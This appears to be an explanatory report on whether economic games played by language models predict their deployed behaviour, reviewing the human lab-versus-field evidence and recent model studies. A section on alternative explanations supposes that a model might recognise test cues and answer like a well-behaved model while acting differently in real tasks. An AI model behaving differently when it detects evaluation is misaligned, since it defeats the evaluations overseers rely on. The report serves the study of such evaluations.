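# Do economic games played by AI systems predict how they behave in deployment?

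## What are the games, and what would it mean for them to predict deployed behaviour?

Economic games are short experiments with fixed rules in which people divide money or choose whether to cooperate. Economists and psychologists have long used them to measure fairness, trust and selfishness. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and treated the choices as evidence of the models' character. For example, they would score a model as generous if it offered a stranger half of an imaginary $100. That score may or may not predict what the model does in deployment, such as when it haggles with a supplier or divides a real budget.

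### The five games

Game theory describes a game by its players, the actions open to each of them, and the payoffs from each combination of actions. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player can do better by changing only their own action. *Economic Games*, a guide for researchers (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), works out the equilibria on the assumption that every player wants as much money as possible and nothing else. Game theory does not require this assumption, so a player who cares about a stranger's income can give money away and still be rational.

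In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives $100 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. The dictator keeps the rest, so a self-interested dictator gives nothing.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $100 with a responder, who can accept or reject the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A self-interested responder would rather take $1 than get nothing, so a self-interested proposer who expects this offers $1 (or nothing, if the responder would accept even that).

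In the trust game, an investor with $100 can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player returns as much as they like. If the investor sends $50, the second player receives $150, and if they return $75, the investor ends with $125. But a self-interested second player returns nothing, so an investor who expects this sends nothing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (7 instead of 5 if the other cooperates, 3 instead of 1 if the other defects), so both defect and end with 3 each.

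The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) used a version in which four players start with $20 each, choose how much to put into a common account, and each receive an amount equal to half the total. If all four put in everything, each leaves with $40. But a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so self-interested players contribute nothing and each leaves with $20.

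Researchers use each game to measure particular traits. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) links the dictator game to altruism, the ultimatum game to fairness and spite, and the public goods game to free-riding, altruism and cooperation. Inferring a trait from a choice is uncertain, though, because different motives can lead to the same choice. A proposer who offers $40 in the ultimatum game may care about fairness or may fear rejection. Only the dictator game removes that fear, which is why it has become the usual measure of generosity.

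Games with the same name can have different rules. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) wrote ultimatum scenarios in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects the offer, because they found it very hard to invent convincing stories in which the proposer lost the money too. A responder who rejects an offer in this version loses money without punishing the proposer, unlike in the standard game.

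Thielmann and colleagues report that people in laboratory dictator games give away about 30 per cent of their endowment on average, although the self-interested equilibrium is to give nothing. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found no model whose giving in the dictator game matched the human average. What psychologists have learned about the games as measures of people may therefore not hold for models.

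### How a language model plays

Because a model receives and returns text, the whole experiment has to fit into a prompt. The text usually starts with a system prompt, which sets the model's role, followed by a user message with the rules and the question. For the public goods game, the system prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* describes the model as a participant in a game with three other players. The user message gives the $20 endowment and the payoff rule, and requires a single integer with no other text. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses a similarly short prompt for the dictator game. It asks how the model would like to divide $100 and instructs it to put the other player's amount in square brackets. The fixed format lets a program collect thousands of answers.

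In games with several rounds, the model needs a record of earlier rounds. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, included in each prompt the rules, the moves and payoffs from each earlier round, and a request for the next choice. The prompts labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F, so that the word "cooperate" could not bias the answer, and the letters and their order changed at random between trials.

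A single answer from a language model tells a researcher little, because the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and the software draws from them. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. Affonso set it at 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The same prompt can yield $50 on one run and $30 on the next, so researchers repeat it and report an average or a distribution. The number of repetitions varies a good deal. Affonso ran five trials for each combination of game and opponent with 16 models, but only one with the nine frontier models, and acknowledges that this limits the precision of the individual estimates. A small difference between two models in such data may be due to chance.

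The standard reason for trusting a game over a questionnaire is that the players have real money at stake. Thielmann and colleagues point out that anyone can claim on a questionnaire to be generous, whereas a player in a paid game has to give up money to look generous. A model isn't paid, so it loses nothing by giving away the $100 in its prompt. Its choice in a dictator game may therefore be closer to a questionnaire answer than to a paid decision.

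### What a prediction would have to get right

The rest of this report uses four terms repeatedly. A disposition is a model's tendency to make a certain kind of choice, such as sharing or keeping money, across many situations. Deployment is the use of a model for real work, where its outputs affect users or third parties. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts behaviour in another setting. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, whether or not it mentions the test or acts on it.

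Predictive validity comes in two kinds that are easy to confuse. Rank prediction holds when game scores put models in the same order as their deployed behaviour does. Level prediction holds when the amount shared or the rate of cooperation in the game is close to that in deployment. Three invented models can illustrate the difference, if we assume that someone could measure, in both settings, how many dollars out of every 100 each one gives to the other side.

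| | In the game | In deployment, case 1 | In deployment, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Model B | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Model C | 30 | 10 | 30 |

In case 1 the ranking is perfect, but every level is wrong by 20. In case 2 the ranking is reversed, so the most generous model in the game is the least generous in deployment. The average error is 20 in both cases (in case 2 the three errors are 40, 20 and 0), so average error alone can't distinguish a useful test from a misleading one. The ranking can also be wrong when the levels are nearly right. If three models give 41, 40 and 39 in the game and 39, 40 and 41 in deployment, no level is off by more than 2, but the ranking is reversed.

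Which kind of prediction matters depends on the decision. A company that wants the most accommodating of three models for its complaints desk needs only the ranking, so the case 1 scores would be enough. A company deciding how large a refund a model may grant without approval needs the level. It could subtract 20 from the case 1 scores, but only after someone had measured behaviour in deployment and found that the scores were 20 too high.

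Any claim that the games predict deployment also has to say which deployed behaviour corresponds to giving in the game, and whose money is being given. The dictator divides money that is its own within the game, but a purchasing agent that concedes $50 to a seller gives up its client's money, and the client may regard that generosity as a fault. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the dictator and ultimatum games to examine whether people expect different behaviour from a model acting on somebody's behalf than from a person.

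Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, isolate one assumption behind such claims. They divide a decision problem into x, which is everything that affects payoffs, and z, which is the rest of the presentation. In an ultimatum game, x covers the stake, the possible offers, the players' roles and the consequences of rejection, while z includes details such as whether the proposer is "Participant 365" or "Employee 47". Behaviour is portable if the probability of each choice depends on x alone. To test this, they fit a simple statistical model to a language model's choices under some descriptions and use it to predict choices under a description they held back. They then compare it with a statistical model fitted directly to choices under the held-back description. They often found a gap between the two, which means that the description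 itself affected the choices.

Portability and predictive validity are related but different. If a new description lowered every model's giving by 20, portability would fail and the game would no longer predict how much each model gives, but it would still predict how the models rank, as in case 1. Perfect portability across rewordings would not guarantee predictive validity, because real work changes the payoffs as well as the description. A procurement task, for example, has deadlines, instructions from a client and a counterpart who writes back.

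### Other explanations of a generous choice

Suppose a model gives $50 in the dictator game. The score would be useful if it reflected a disposition to share that would show up again when the model handles real money. At least three other explanations could also explain the $50.

The model may be repeating what it has read. The experiments are famous, and models' training text very probably includes their rules and results. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports that the economist John Horton, who proposed using language models as simulated economic subjects in 2023, thought models have likely absorbed many of the experiments but do not overfit to the published results. If he is wrong, the $50 mostly reflects those results and is little help in predicting how the model would handle a supplier negotiation that resembles no published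 experiment.

Training may also have produced a habit specific to prompts of this kind. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer puts it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and behave as the developer wants. A brief question about sharing money with a stranger resembles a question about good values, and a model could learn to answer it well without changing how it handles a purchase over forty emails. Whether the game predicts deployed behaviour therefore depends on how broad the habit is. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) suggests that training for agreeableness could lead models to concede too early in negotiations. A habit that broad would carry over to deployment, so the game would be predictive, although it would be measuring agreeableness when researchers thought they were measuring fairness.

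A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. A canonical game, meaning a game in the form used in published experiments, contains many test cues, which are features of a prompt that suggest a test. Examples are a named game, a tidy set of payoffs and an instruction to reply with one integer. A model that responds to these cues might answer as a well-behaved model should, but act differently in tasks without them. Its score would then be least reliable as a guide to its behaviour in deployment, which is what people want to use it for.

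All three could be partly true of the same model, alongside a real disposition. Which one explains the scores may not matter when forecasting for models and tasks like those already tested, but a correlation that has a different cause from the one assumed can disappear with the next model or kind of task. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a critique of tests for AI shopping agents, treats this as a problem of construct validity, which is how well a procedure captures what the researcher wants to measure. It warns that in economic simulations, the test environment partly creates the behaviour that researchers later credit to the agent.

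### Why the question has become practical

Chan and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should test how well models handle cooperation problems before deploying them. They treated the use of models in negotiation as a future development, and said that a real pre-deployment evaluation would need much more work to identify the relevant kinds of conflict. Since then, the use of models in such roles has grown faster than the work on evaluating them. Affonso points to Perplexity's shopping assistant, which executes purchases, and to Amazon's Rufus, which serves hundreds of millions of customers. Albayaydh and Zhao describe Agent2Agent, a protocol Google announced in 2025 that lets one company's AI agent delegate to and negotiate with another's. More than 150 organisations had adopted it by 2026. The protocol specifies how agents exchange messages but doesn't ensure that the bargains they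 reach are fair or efficient, so the outcome depends on the models' own tendencies.

Researchers have begun to present game studies as a guide to those tendencies. Affonso proposes a battery of 38 games as a benchmark for agents in economic roles, and writes that the dispositions it measures "determine the cooperative outcomes of every economic interaction these models mediate". One of Affonso's warnings is that a firm that replaces GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini as its procurement agent would get a model that defects 33 times more often. This is a level prediction about deployment, and the figure is wrong even for the games. Affonso reports cooperation rates of 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, so defection less than doubles. The 33 is the factor by which cooperation falls between GPT-4o Mini and a third model, GPT-5 Nano. The more modest claim that GPT-5 Mini would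 be the less cooperative buyer is a rank prediction, and could well be right. Affonso has no deployment data to check either prediction, and lists transfer to natural-language dealings with real economic stakes among the things still to test.

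## Did the games predict what people do outside the laboratory?

Economists debated this question for years, and their evidence suggests that a person's choices in the standard games only weakly predict how generous or cooperative that person is elsewhere. The games predict behavior better when researchers design them to resemble the situation they are interested in.

### Why laboratory generosity may not travel

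Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, set out the case against the games with a simple model of choice. Person i, who takes action a, gets the utility

U_i(a, v, n, s) = M_i(a, v, n, s) + W_i(a, v)

W is the effect of the action on the person's wealth, and M is the moral satisfaction or discomfort it brings. v is the stakes, n is the strength of the social norm against the action, and s is the amount of scrutiny. As an invented example, suppose that keeping all of $10 is worth 10 to a dictator, minus moral discomfort of 6 when an experimenter is watching or 2 in private, while an even split is worth 5 and causes no discomfort. The dictator splits the money when watched (5 against 4) and keeps it when alone (8 against 5). The dictator's preferences are the same in both settings, but anyone who extrapolated from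 the laboratory would get the private choice wrong.

Levitt and List's main evidence on scrutiny is an experiment that List ran with sports-card traders. In the laboratory, sellers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although the rules did not oblige them to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know that anyone was recording their behaviour. There, higher offers did little to improve the quality of the cards unless the buyer could check it and might come back as a customer.

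In a dictator game with $10, Hoffman and colleagues found that 22 of 48 dictators gave at least $3 under ordinary conditions, but only 12 of 77 did when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List acknowledge that two other studies cast doubt on this result.

They also argue that experimenters do not fully control the context. Players defect at very different rates in a prisoner's dilemma depending on whether the experimenter calls it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. Players also bring their own context. When the Orma, a herding people in Kenya, played a public goods game, they recognised it as a harambee, a local collection for a road or a school, and gave generously.

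The evidence on stakes and on selection is weaker. One study found that the median dictator offer fell from 40 to 20 per cent when the amount to be divided rose from $10 to $100, but another found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40. Selection could matter because people who volunteer for experiments may be unusually cooperative. The card dealers who declined List's invitation to the laboratory were less generous at the show than those who accepted, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant.

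The last objection is that a game restricts what people can do and how long they can do it. A generous person might prefer to give time instead of money, which a dictator game doesn't allow. In one field experiment, workers who received an unexpectedly generous wage worked harder for the first few hours, and after that no harder than anyone else. Levitt and List accept that games can understate generosity as well as overstate it, since people are often more generous to family and friends than to the anonymous strangers in a game.

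### The replies

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, object to the assumption that field data are more "real" than laboratory data. They treat an outcome as a function of the cause under study, such as a wage, and all the remaining conditions. The effect of the cause usually depends on those conditions, so results from a card show or a laboratory may not apply in a third setting. Falk and Heckman add that the laboratory is a good place to study most objections to laboratory experiments, because a researcher can add observers or raise the stakes. In one gift-exchange experiment, participants still repaid generous wages with effort when the stakes equaled three months' income.

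This is a good defence of experiments that test theories. It is a weaker defence of using game scores as forecasts, because Falk and Heckman themselves say that applying a finding to a new population or environment requires a model of how it differs from the original.

Colin Camerer's 2011 reply to Levitt and List argued that laboratory results do generalise when the experiment closely matches the field setting. He also described a consensus among experimental economists that "realism, generalizability, or external validity are not especially important". External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the study that produced it. Economists' papers on the games suggest that many of them do care about it. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers that used the games without any field data, all from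 the five leading economics journals. In 34 of them, the researchers named real settings to which they expected the games to relate, including charity, labour relations and negotiations.

### Seven games and five situations

In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) compared many games with several behaviours in the same people, whereas most studies that compare the laboratory with the field look at one game and one behaviour. They recruited 363 participants in London, most of them current or former students, for three sessions in one week. In the first session, participants reported how often they had done 20 helpful things, such as giving money to a charity. In the second, they made eight kinds of decision across seven games played for real money: two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a public goods game.

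The third session was a decoy. Participants chose between consumer products, collected £30 in notes and coins, and left one at a time. Outside, each met a research assistant who asked for one of five things. The participants did not know this was part of the study.

| Request | Participants | Share who agreed or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
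| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

Pairing the eight decisions with the five requests gives 40 correlations. According to an LSE (London School of Economics) summary of the published paper, only one was statistically significant, and none remained so after a correction for multiple tests. A test at the usual 5 per cent level gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no real relationship, so 40 such tests would produce about two false positives on average, more than the one significant result found. That result was a correlation of 0.54 between the amount sent in the trust game and donations to the children's charity. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez see no theoretical reason why those two should be related when giving in the dictator game and giving to the same charity were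 not.

About two thirds of the correlations between game decisions were significant, so participants were fairly consistent from one game to the next, but this consistency did not extend to their behavior in the corridor outside. Only three of the eight decisions correlated with self-reported past helpfulness, and none of those correlations was above 0.2. A test can therefore give consistent scores across similar tasks and still have little predictive validity. This is a warning for studies that treat a model's consistency across several games as evidence of a disposition that will appear in deployment.

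The study can rule out a strong link more reliably than a weak one. With 50 people, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant, and the threshold is nearer 0.4 for decisions that only half the participants made. If the true correlation were 0.14, a test with 50 people would miss it about five times in six.

The figure of 0.14 comes from the meta-analysis in *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), the published version of the study. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that, in this meta-analysis, 39.7 per cent of the correlations from earlier studies were significant and the average was 0.14. The LSE summary puts the significant share at about a third. A correlation of 0.14 means that the game accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour outside the laboratory.

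Even this may be too high. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla point out that researchers have not agreed which behaviour each game should predict. Researchers can therefore explain a missing correlation by saying that the game was never meant for that setting, and can easily think of an analogy to explain a correlation they do find. This makes positive results easier to publish than negative ones.

### The studies that found a link

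Still, of the earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez discuss, seven found significant correlations between games and behaviour outside the laboratory, five found none and fourteen had mixed results. Several of the positive studies concern behaviour with serious consequences for the people involved. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) found that fishers who cooperated more in a public goods game also did less to deplete a shared fishery. Karlan (2005) ran a trust game with members of a Peruvian lending programme and followed their finances for up to a year. Those who returned more money in the game were less likely to default on their loans, but the amount people sent did not similarly predict their financial decisions. Both games are clearly similar in structure to the behaviour they were compared with. Returning an investor's money, for example, is a lot like repaying a loan.

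Wang and Navarro-Martinez directly tested whether games predict behavior better when they more closely resemble the real situation. They tried to predict how much students in Barcelona would give to a charity collector who approached them in a university square. Beforehand, each student had played one or two of four dictator games, which varied in how closely they resembled that encounter.

| Game | Correlation with the donation in the square |
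|---|---|
| Standard game, with another student as recipient | 0.21 |
| Recipient is a charity | about 0.18 |
| Charity, and the player has earned the money | about 0.58 |
| Charity, earned money, and a collector asking in person | 0.65 |

Having players earn the money made by far the largest difference, and it also brought the share who gave nothing in the game closer to the share in the square. Between 50 and 59 per cent of the students who had played a game gave nothing in the square. In the laboratory, 25 per cent gave nothing in the standard game and 15 per cent in the charity game, but 47 per cent gave nothing when they had earned the money.

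A correlation of 0.65 is very high for behaviour on two different days, but by the fourth game the students were putting coins into a charity collector's bucket at the laboratory door, and the experiment measured whether they would do almost the same thing a few days later. The prediction was also narrow, because when the researchers later emailed the same students a link about volunteering, the more realistic games predicted who would show interest no better than the standard one did. So the result supports Camerer on closely matched experiments and Levitt and List on the standard games. On this evidence, an imitation of procurement would be better than a dictator game for forecasting how a model will handle procurement.

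With people too, a game can give some indication of who donates more but be badly wrong about the amounts. Levitt and List describe a study by Benz and Meier, who compared donations in an experiment with the same people's donations to the same charities over several years. The two were somewhat correlated, but people who had never given to the charities before gave them 60 per cent of their money in the experiment.

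### Does the experiment create the giving?

Some results suggest that people in dictator games give partly in response to the game itself. Nicholas Bardsley and John List, working separately, added the option of taking money from the other player. Levitt and List describe a version in which the dictator could give away any part of $10 or take up to $10 from the other person. Dictators gave little when they could also take.

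This is hard to explain if giving reflects a fixed concern for the other person's income. Someone who prefers giving $3 to giving nothing should still prefer it when taking $5 is also possible, since those two options haven't changed. But giving nothing is the meanest choice in the standard game, and only a moderate one in the new game, halfway between taking everything and giving everything. A player who wants to avoid looking mean therefore has to give money only in the standard game. An experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber is consistent with this explanation. When people could pay to avoid the dictator game, many did, including some who would otherwise have shared.

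Winking and Mizer (2013), in *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*, went further and hid the experiment from participants. At bus stops in Las Vegas, an actor gave people casino chips that he said he had no time to cash, while a second actor stood nearby as a possible recipient. Nobody gave the second actor anything, even when the first suggested sharing. Other people did share when the researchers told them they were in an experiment. This is the most direct evidence that people give because they know they are being studied, though the sample was small and a windfall at a bus stop also differs from a laboratory game in other ways.

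One possible mechanism is an experimenter demand effect, in which participants change their behaviour to fit what they think the researcher expects. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) developed a way to estimate upper and lower bounds on behaviour without this effect. They tell one group that they expect participants to give more, and another that they expect participants to give less. Suppose the first group gives $3.20 on average and the second $2.90. If these explicit statements influence people at least as much as any hint in the ordinary instructions, the average amount people would give without either influence lies between the two. A small difference means that demand effects cannot explain much. The researchers applied the method to eleven standard tasks and concluded that typical demand effects are probably modest.

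A later study, *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), tested 2,254 participants on a dictator game, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. Some participants were told the hypothesis and others were not. Knowing the hypothesis changed what participants believed the study was for, but there was no evidence that it changed their answers.

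These findings are compatible with the bus stop result. Everyone in the online experiments knew they were in a study, whether or not they knew the hypothesis. The 2025 experiments tested only the desire to please a researcher by confirming a hypothesis, which is a different motive from wanting to look decent to whoever reads the answer.

### Real and imaginary money

Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, tested whether payment matters in online experiments, where the sums are often tiny. They asked 1,195 people in Britain to divide £1 with a stranger. One group was always paid, another had a one in ten chance of payment, and a third made a hypothetical choice. Average giving did not differ significantly between the groups. When they repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 people, the group that was always paid was more selfish than the other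 two.

Hypothetical answers were less scattered at both £1 and £5, bunching around the equal split. The researchers had expected more scatter, because people might not take a hypothetical question seriously.

In a further experiment with 299 people, only about 30 per cent of those who read that the payments were "hypothetical" understood that they would receive no money from the game. Among those asked to imagine the situation, about 10 per cent understood this. According to *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), the published version, only the explicit statement that "unfortunately, the money is not real" reduced the confusion. Many people in the hypothetical groups may therefore have believed that they were playing for money. If so, the study understates the difference between real and imaginary stakes.

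### Which of these reasons apply to a language model?

The problems of context and restricted choices also apply directly to AI models. If a prompt allows only gifts from $0 to $100, giving nothing is the least generous choice available to a model, just as it is for a person. A researcher can let the model take money instead by changing one sentence. The gap in length between the game and behavior outside it is also greater for models than for people, since a game may require only a single integer while a deployed agent may work through hundreds of steps.

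A model has no money of its own to lose in either the game or deployment, so the two do not differ in personal stakes as they do for people. For the same reason, paying a model would not make its answers more truthful. When a researcher compares a model's answer with the average from paid participants, those participants differ from the model in being paid as well as in being human. People who know that the money is imaginary would be a fairer comparison, and the British results suggest that such people favour the equal split.

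Scrutiny is harder to classify. A person playing the dictator game in a laboratory may worry about what the experimenter thinks, or about meeting the other player later. A model has no reputation of its own to protect in this way, and it starts each conversation with no record of the last unless the developer has added a memory feature. But a trained habit of giving approved answers could produce the same generous choice without any concern about an observer. Later sections cover whether models detect tests and respond to them, and how they respond to a researcher's stated expectations.

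Self-selection is largely not a problem with AI models, because they do not volunteer for experiments. A related problem is that the version a researcher tests may have different instructions and tools from the version a company deploys.

Testing models also avoids some practical difficulties of testing people, because a researcher can give a model every game and every field task thousands of times, each in a fresh conversation. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez spread their study over three days so that one task would not influence the next, and each participant received only one of the five requests. Wang and Navarro-Martinez needed control groups to check that the games had not affected later donations.

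But repeating a game only makes each model's score more precise. Testing whether those scores predict how models rank in deployment requires enough models. A correlation across 25 models has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, as it does across 25 people, and several versions from one developer may be too alike to count as independent cases. If the link between games and deployment is as weak in models as the average link in people, a comparison of a few dozen models would probably miss it.

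## What do language models do in these games, and how far does the wording change it?

In a prisoner's dilemma, some language models almost never cooperate, while others cooperate in most rounds. In games about dividing money, many choose an equal split. But changing a few words of the prompt can change one model's answer by more than the difference between the most and least generous models, so a score only describes how a model behaves under that particular wording.

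### Cooperation in 25 models

The broadest comparison comes from Affonso, who tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public goods game. Across these ten, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent. Both rates are far from the human average of about 37 per cent in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, which Affonso cites from a meta-analysis.

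| Developer | Models | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two Claude Haiku models (the smallest) | 39.3% and 39.8% |
| Anthropic | Four larger Claude models | 69.0% to 71.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Nano | 15.1%, 1.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |

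OpenAI's small models became less cooperative with each generation, while Google's became more cooperative. One version's score is therefore a poor guide to the next version's, probably because of changes in training. Affonso's mistaken warning about defection rests on a 33-fold fall in cooperation, but that figure compares models of different sizes. Between models of the same size, cooperation fell about eightfold for OpenAI's Mini models and tenfold for its Nano models.

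The models differed much less in games of coordination and strategic reasoning. Affonso also reports that models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less in bargaining games. If that is right, a company could not use prisoner's dilemma scores to find an accommodating negotiator, even if the job were itself a simple bargaining game.

The cooperation rates are hard to compare because the models didn't all face the same kinds of opponent. The nine frontier models, which include all four of the larger Claude models, played only against programmed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. The other 16 also played against each other, so they met several opponents that rarely cooperate. Many models reciprocate, so their scores depend on how often their opponents cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent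 had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its opponent had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate about 75 per cent of the time with opponents that cooperate in 80 per cent of rounds, but only about 31 per cent of the time with opponents that cooperate in 30 per cent. Part of the gap between the Haiku models and the larger Claude models may therefore come from the opponents they faced. This doesn't affect the trends among the small OpenAI and Google models, which all faced the same kinds of opponent.

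An average cooperation rate also doesn't show which rounds a model cooperates in. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number. A player who cares only about money should defect in the last round, because the opponent can't retaliate afterwards. If both players expect this, cooperating in round nine can't earn goodwill for round ten, so they should defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Economists call this backward induction. People don't fully follow it, and still cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds.

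Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the tenth. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that they may not apply backward induction. A model that copies its opponent's last move would also cooperate in round ten with anyone who had cooperated in round nine. Whatever the cause, a company whose supplier contracts have a known end date would care more about this last-round difference than about the two models' average cooperation rates.

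All these results come from one plain wording of each game. Affonso planned versions with cover stories, stated goals and personalities, but did not run them at scale.

### Equal splits and the dislike of inequality

In games about dividing money, many models choose half. Economists often explain the same choice in people with a utility function that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. For two players it is

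U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

where x is the player's own money and y is the other player's. Alpha (α) is the cost of each dollar by which the player is behind, and beta (β) is the cost of each dollar by which the player is ahead. For a purely selfish player, both are zero.

A dictator who keeps all of $100 is $100 ahead and gets a utility of 100 − 100β, while an equal split gives 50. The dictator therefore prefers the equal split when β is above 0.5. Up to the equal split, each dollar given away costs $1 and narrows the gap by $2, which adds 2β to utility. Giving therefore raises utility until the shares are equal if β is above 0.5, and lowers it from the first dollar if β is below 0.5, so an amount in between is never the best choice. Giving more than half lowers utility because it costs money and also puts the dictator behind.

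Alpha determines what a responder accepts in the ultimatum game. Accepting a share s below half gives s − α(1 − 2s), and rejecting gives 0, so the responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). If α is 1, the threshold is one third. An offer of $30 out of $100 leaves the responder $40 behind, for a utility of 30 − 40 = −10, so the responder rejects it. An offer of $40 gives 40 − 20 = 20, so the responder accepts. The threshold stays below one half however large α is.

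Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used this function to study models whose parameters are public. In their dictator game, the recipient can reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot and so has no reason to fear rejection. Most models still offered close to half. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little or nothing.

They also ran a game in which one player divides the pot and the other chooses which part to take. Even a selfish player should divide the pot equally in this game, and the models did. Gemma 3 gave half when that was the selfish choice and nothing when it was not, so it responded to the payoffs. A model that chooses half in both games may dislike inequality, or it may choose half regardless of the payoffs.

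Cook and colleagues report each model's aversion to being ahead as a logarithm. Converted back, their estimates are between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models they could fit. (They use alpha and beta the other way round, so this parameter is their alpha.) Both human values they cite are below 0.5, and they conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

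The size of these estimates means little, though, because the choices can show that β is above 0.5 but not how far above. The utility model described in the paper adds random variation of size λ to allow for inconsistent answers, and the probability of each offer depends only on (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ. A larger β with more random variation can therefore produce exactly the same choices as a smaller β with less. Taken literally, a β above 1 would mean that a player who is ahead would rather throw away a dollar than keep it, and the experiment offered no such choice. The amounts given support the same conclusion about people and models more simply, since most of these models gave about half, whereas people give about 30 per cent on average.

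### Offers in the ultimatum game

Models vary more in the ultimatum game. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models using the instructions from a 2011 experiment in northeast India. The villagers divided sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. The models faced the same stakes and an additional one of 200,000 rupees, and answered 150 times in each condition.

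On average, Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 2 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 4 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38 per cent and GPT-5.1 45 per cent. The villagers offered 19 per cent. People usually offer about 40 per cent, but the instructions included a hint that a proposer who wants as much money as possible should offer the minimum. GPT-5.1 was given the same hint and still offered more than people usually do.

A proposer who fears rejection should offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. Only five of the ten models did so consistently, and the others gave more in the dictator game. Neither selfishness nor Fehr and Schmidt's function can explain this, because under both, the threat of rejection can only raise the best offer. Polachek and colleagues interpret it as a failure to tell the two games apart. The wording may also have lowered the ultimatum offers,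 because that prompt was longer and explained why a responder should accept any amount.

In the same experiment, irrelevant details easily affected the models' answers. The prompts stated that the player already had either 0 or 493 rupees. The amount had no significant effect on the villagers, but most models offered less when told they had 493 rupees. Every prompt also began with an instruction to respond as if human. Repeating that instruction near the end raised the offers of seven of the ten models, although it added no information.

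*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) used much shorter prompts, without advice on how to play. It tested six models with pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and kept at least 50 answers for most combinations of model, pot and players. Average offers ranged from 7.5 per cent of the pot for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta.

Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B both offered more than half on average, and in one answer Mistral proposed keeping $1 and giving away $9. A dislike of inequality cannot explain offers above half, because a responder with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences always accepts half, and offering more only costs the proposer money. When the models' answers included reasons, a common one was that a generous offer would reduce the risk of rejection. Araujo and Uhlig warn that the stated reasons may not be what produced the offers.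 If they did produce them, the high offers reflect extreme caution about losing a deal, and a purchasing agent with the same habit would overpay.

Very low offers can be just as costly. If people reject any offer below 25 per cent, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, a person who followed Gemma 3's advice when bargaining with another person would have earned nothing.

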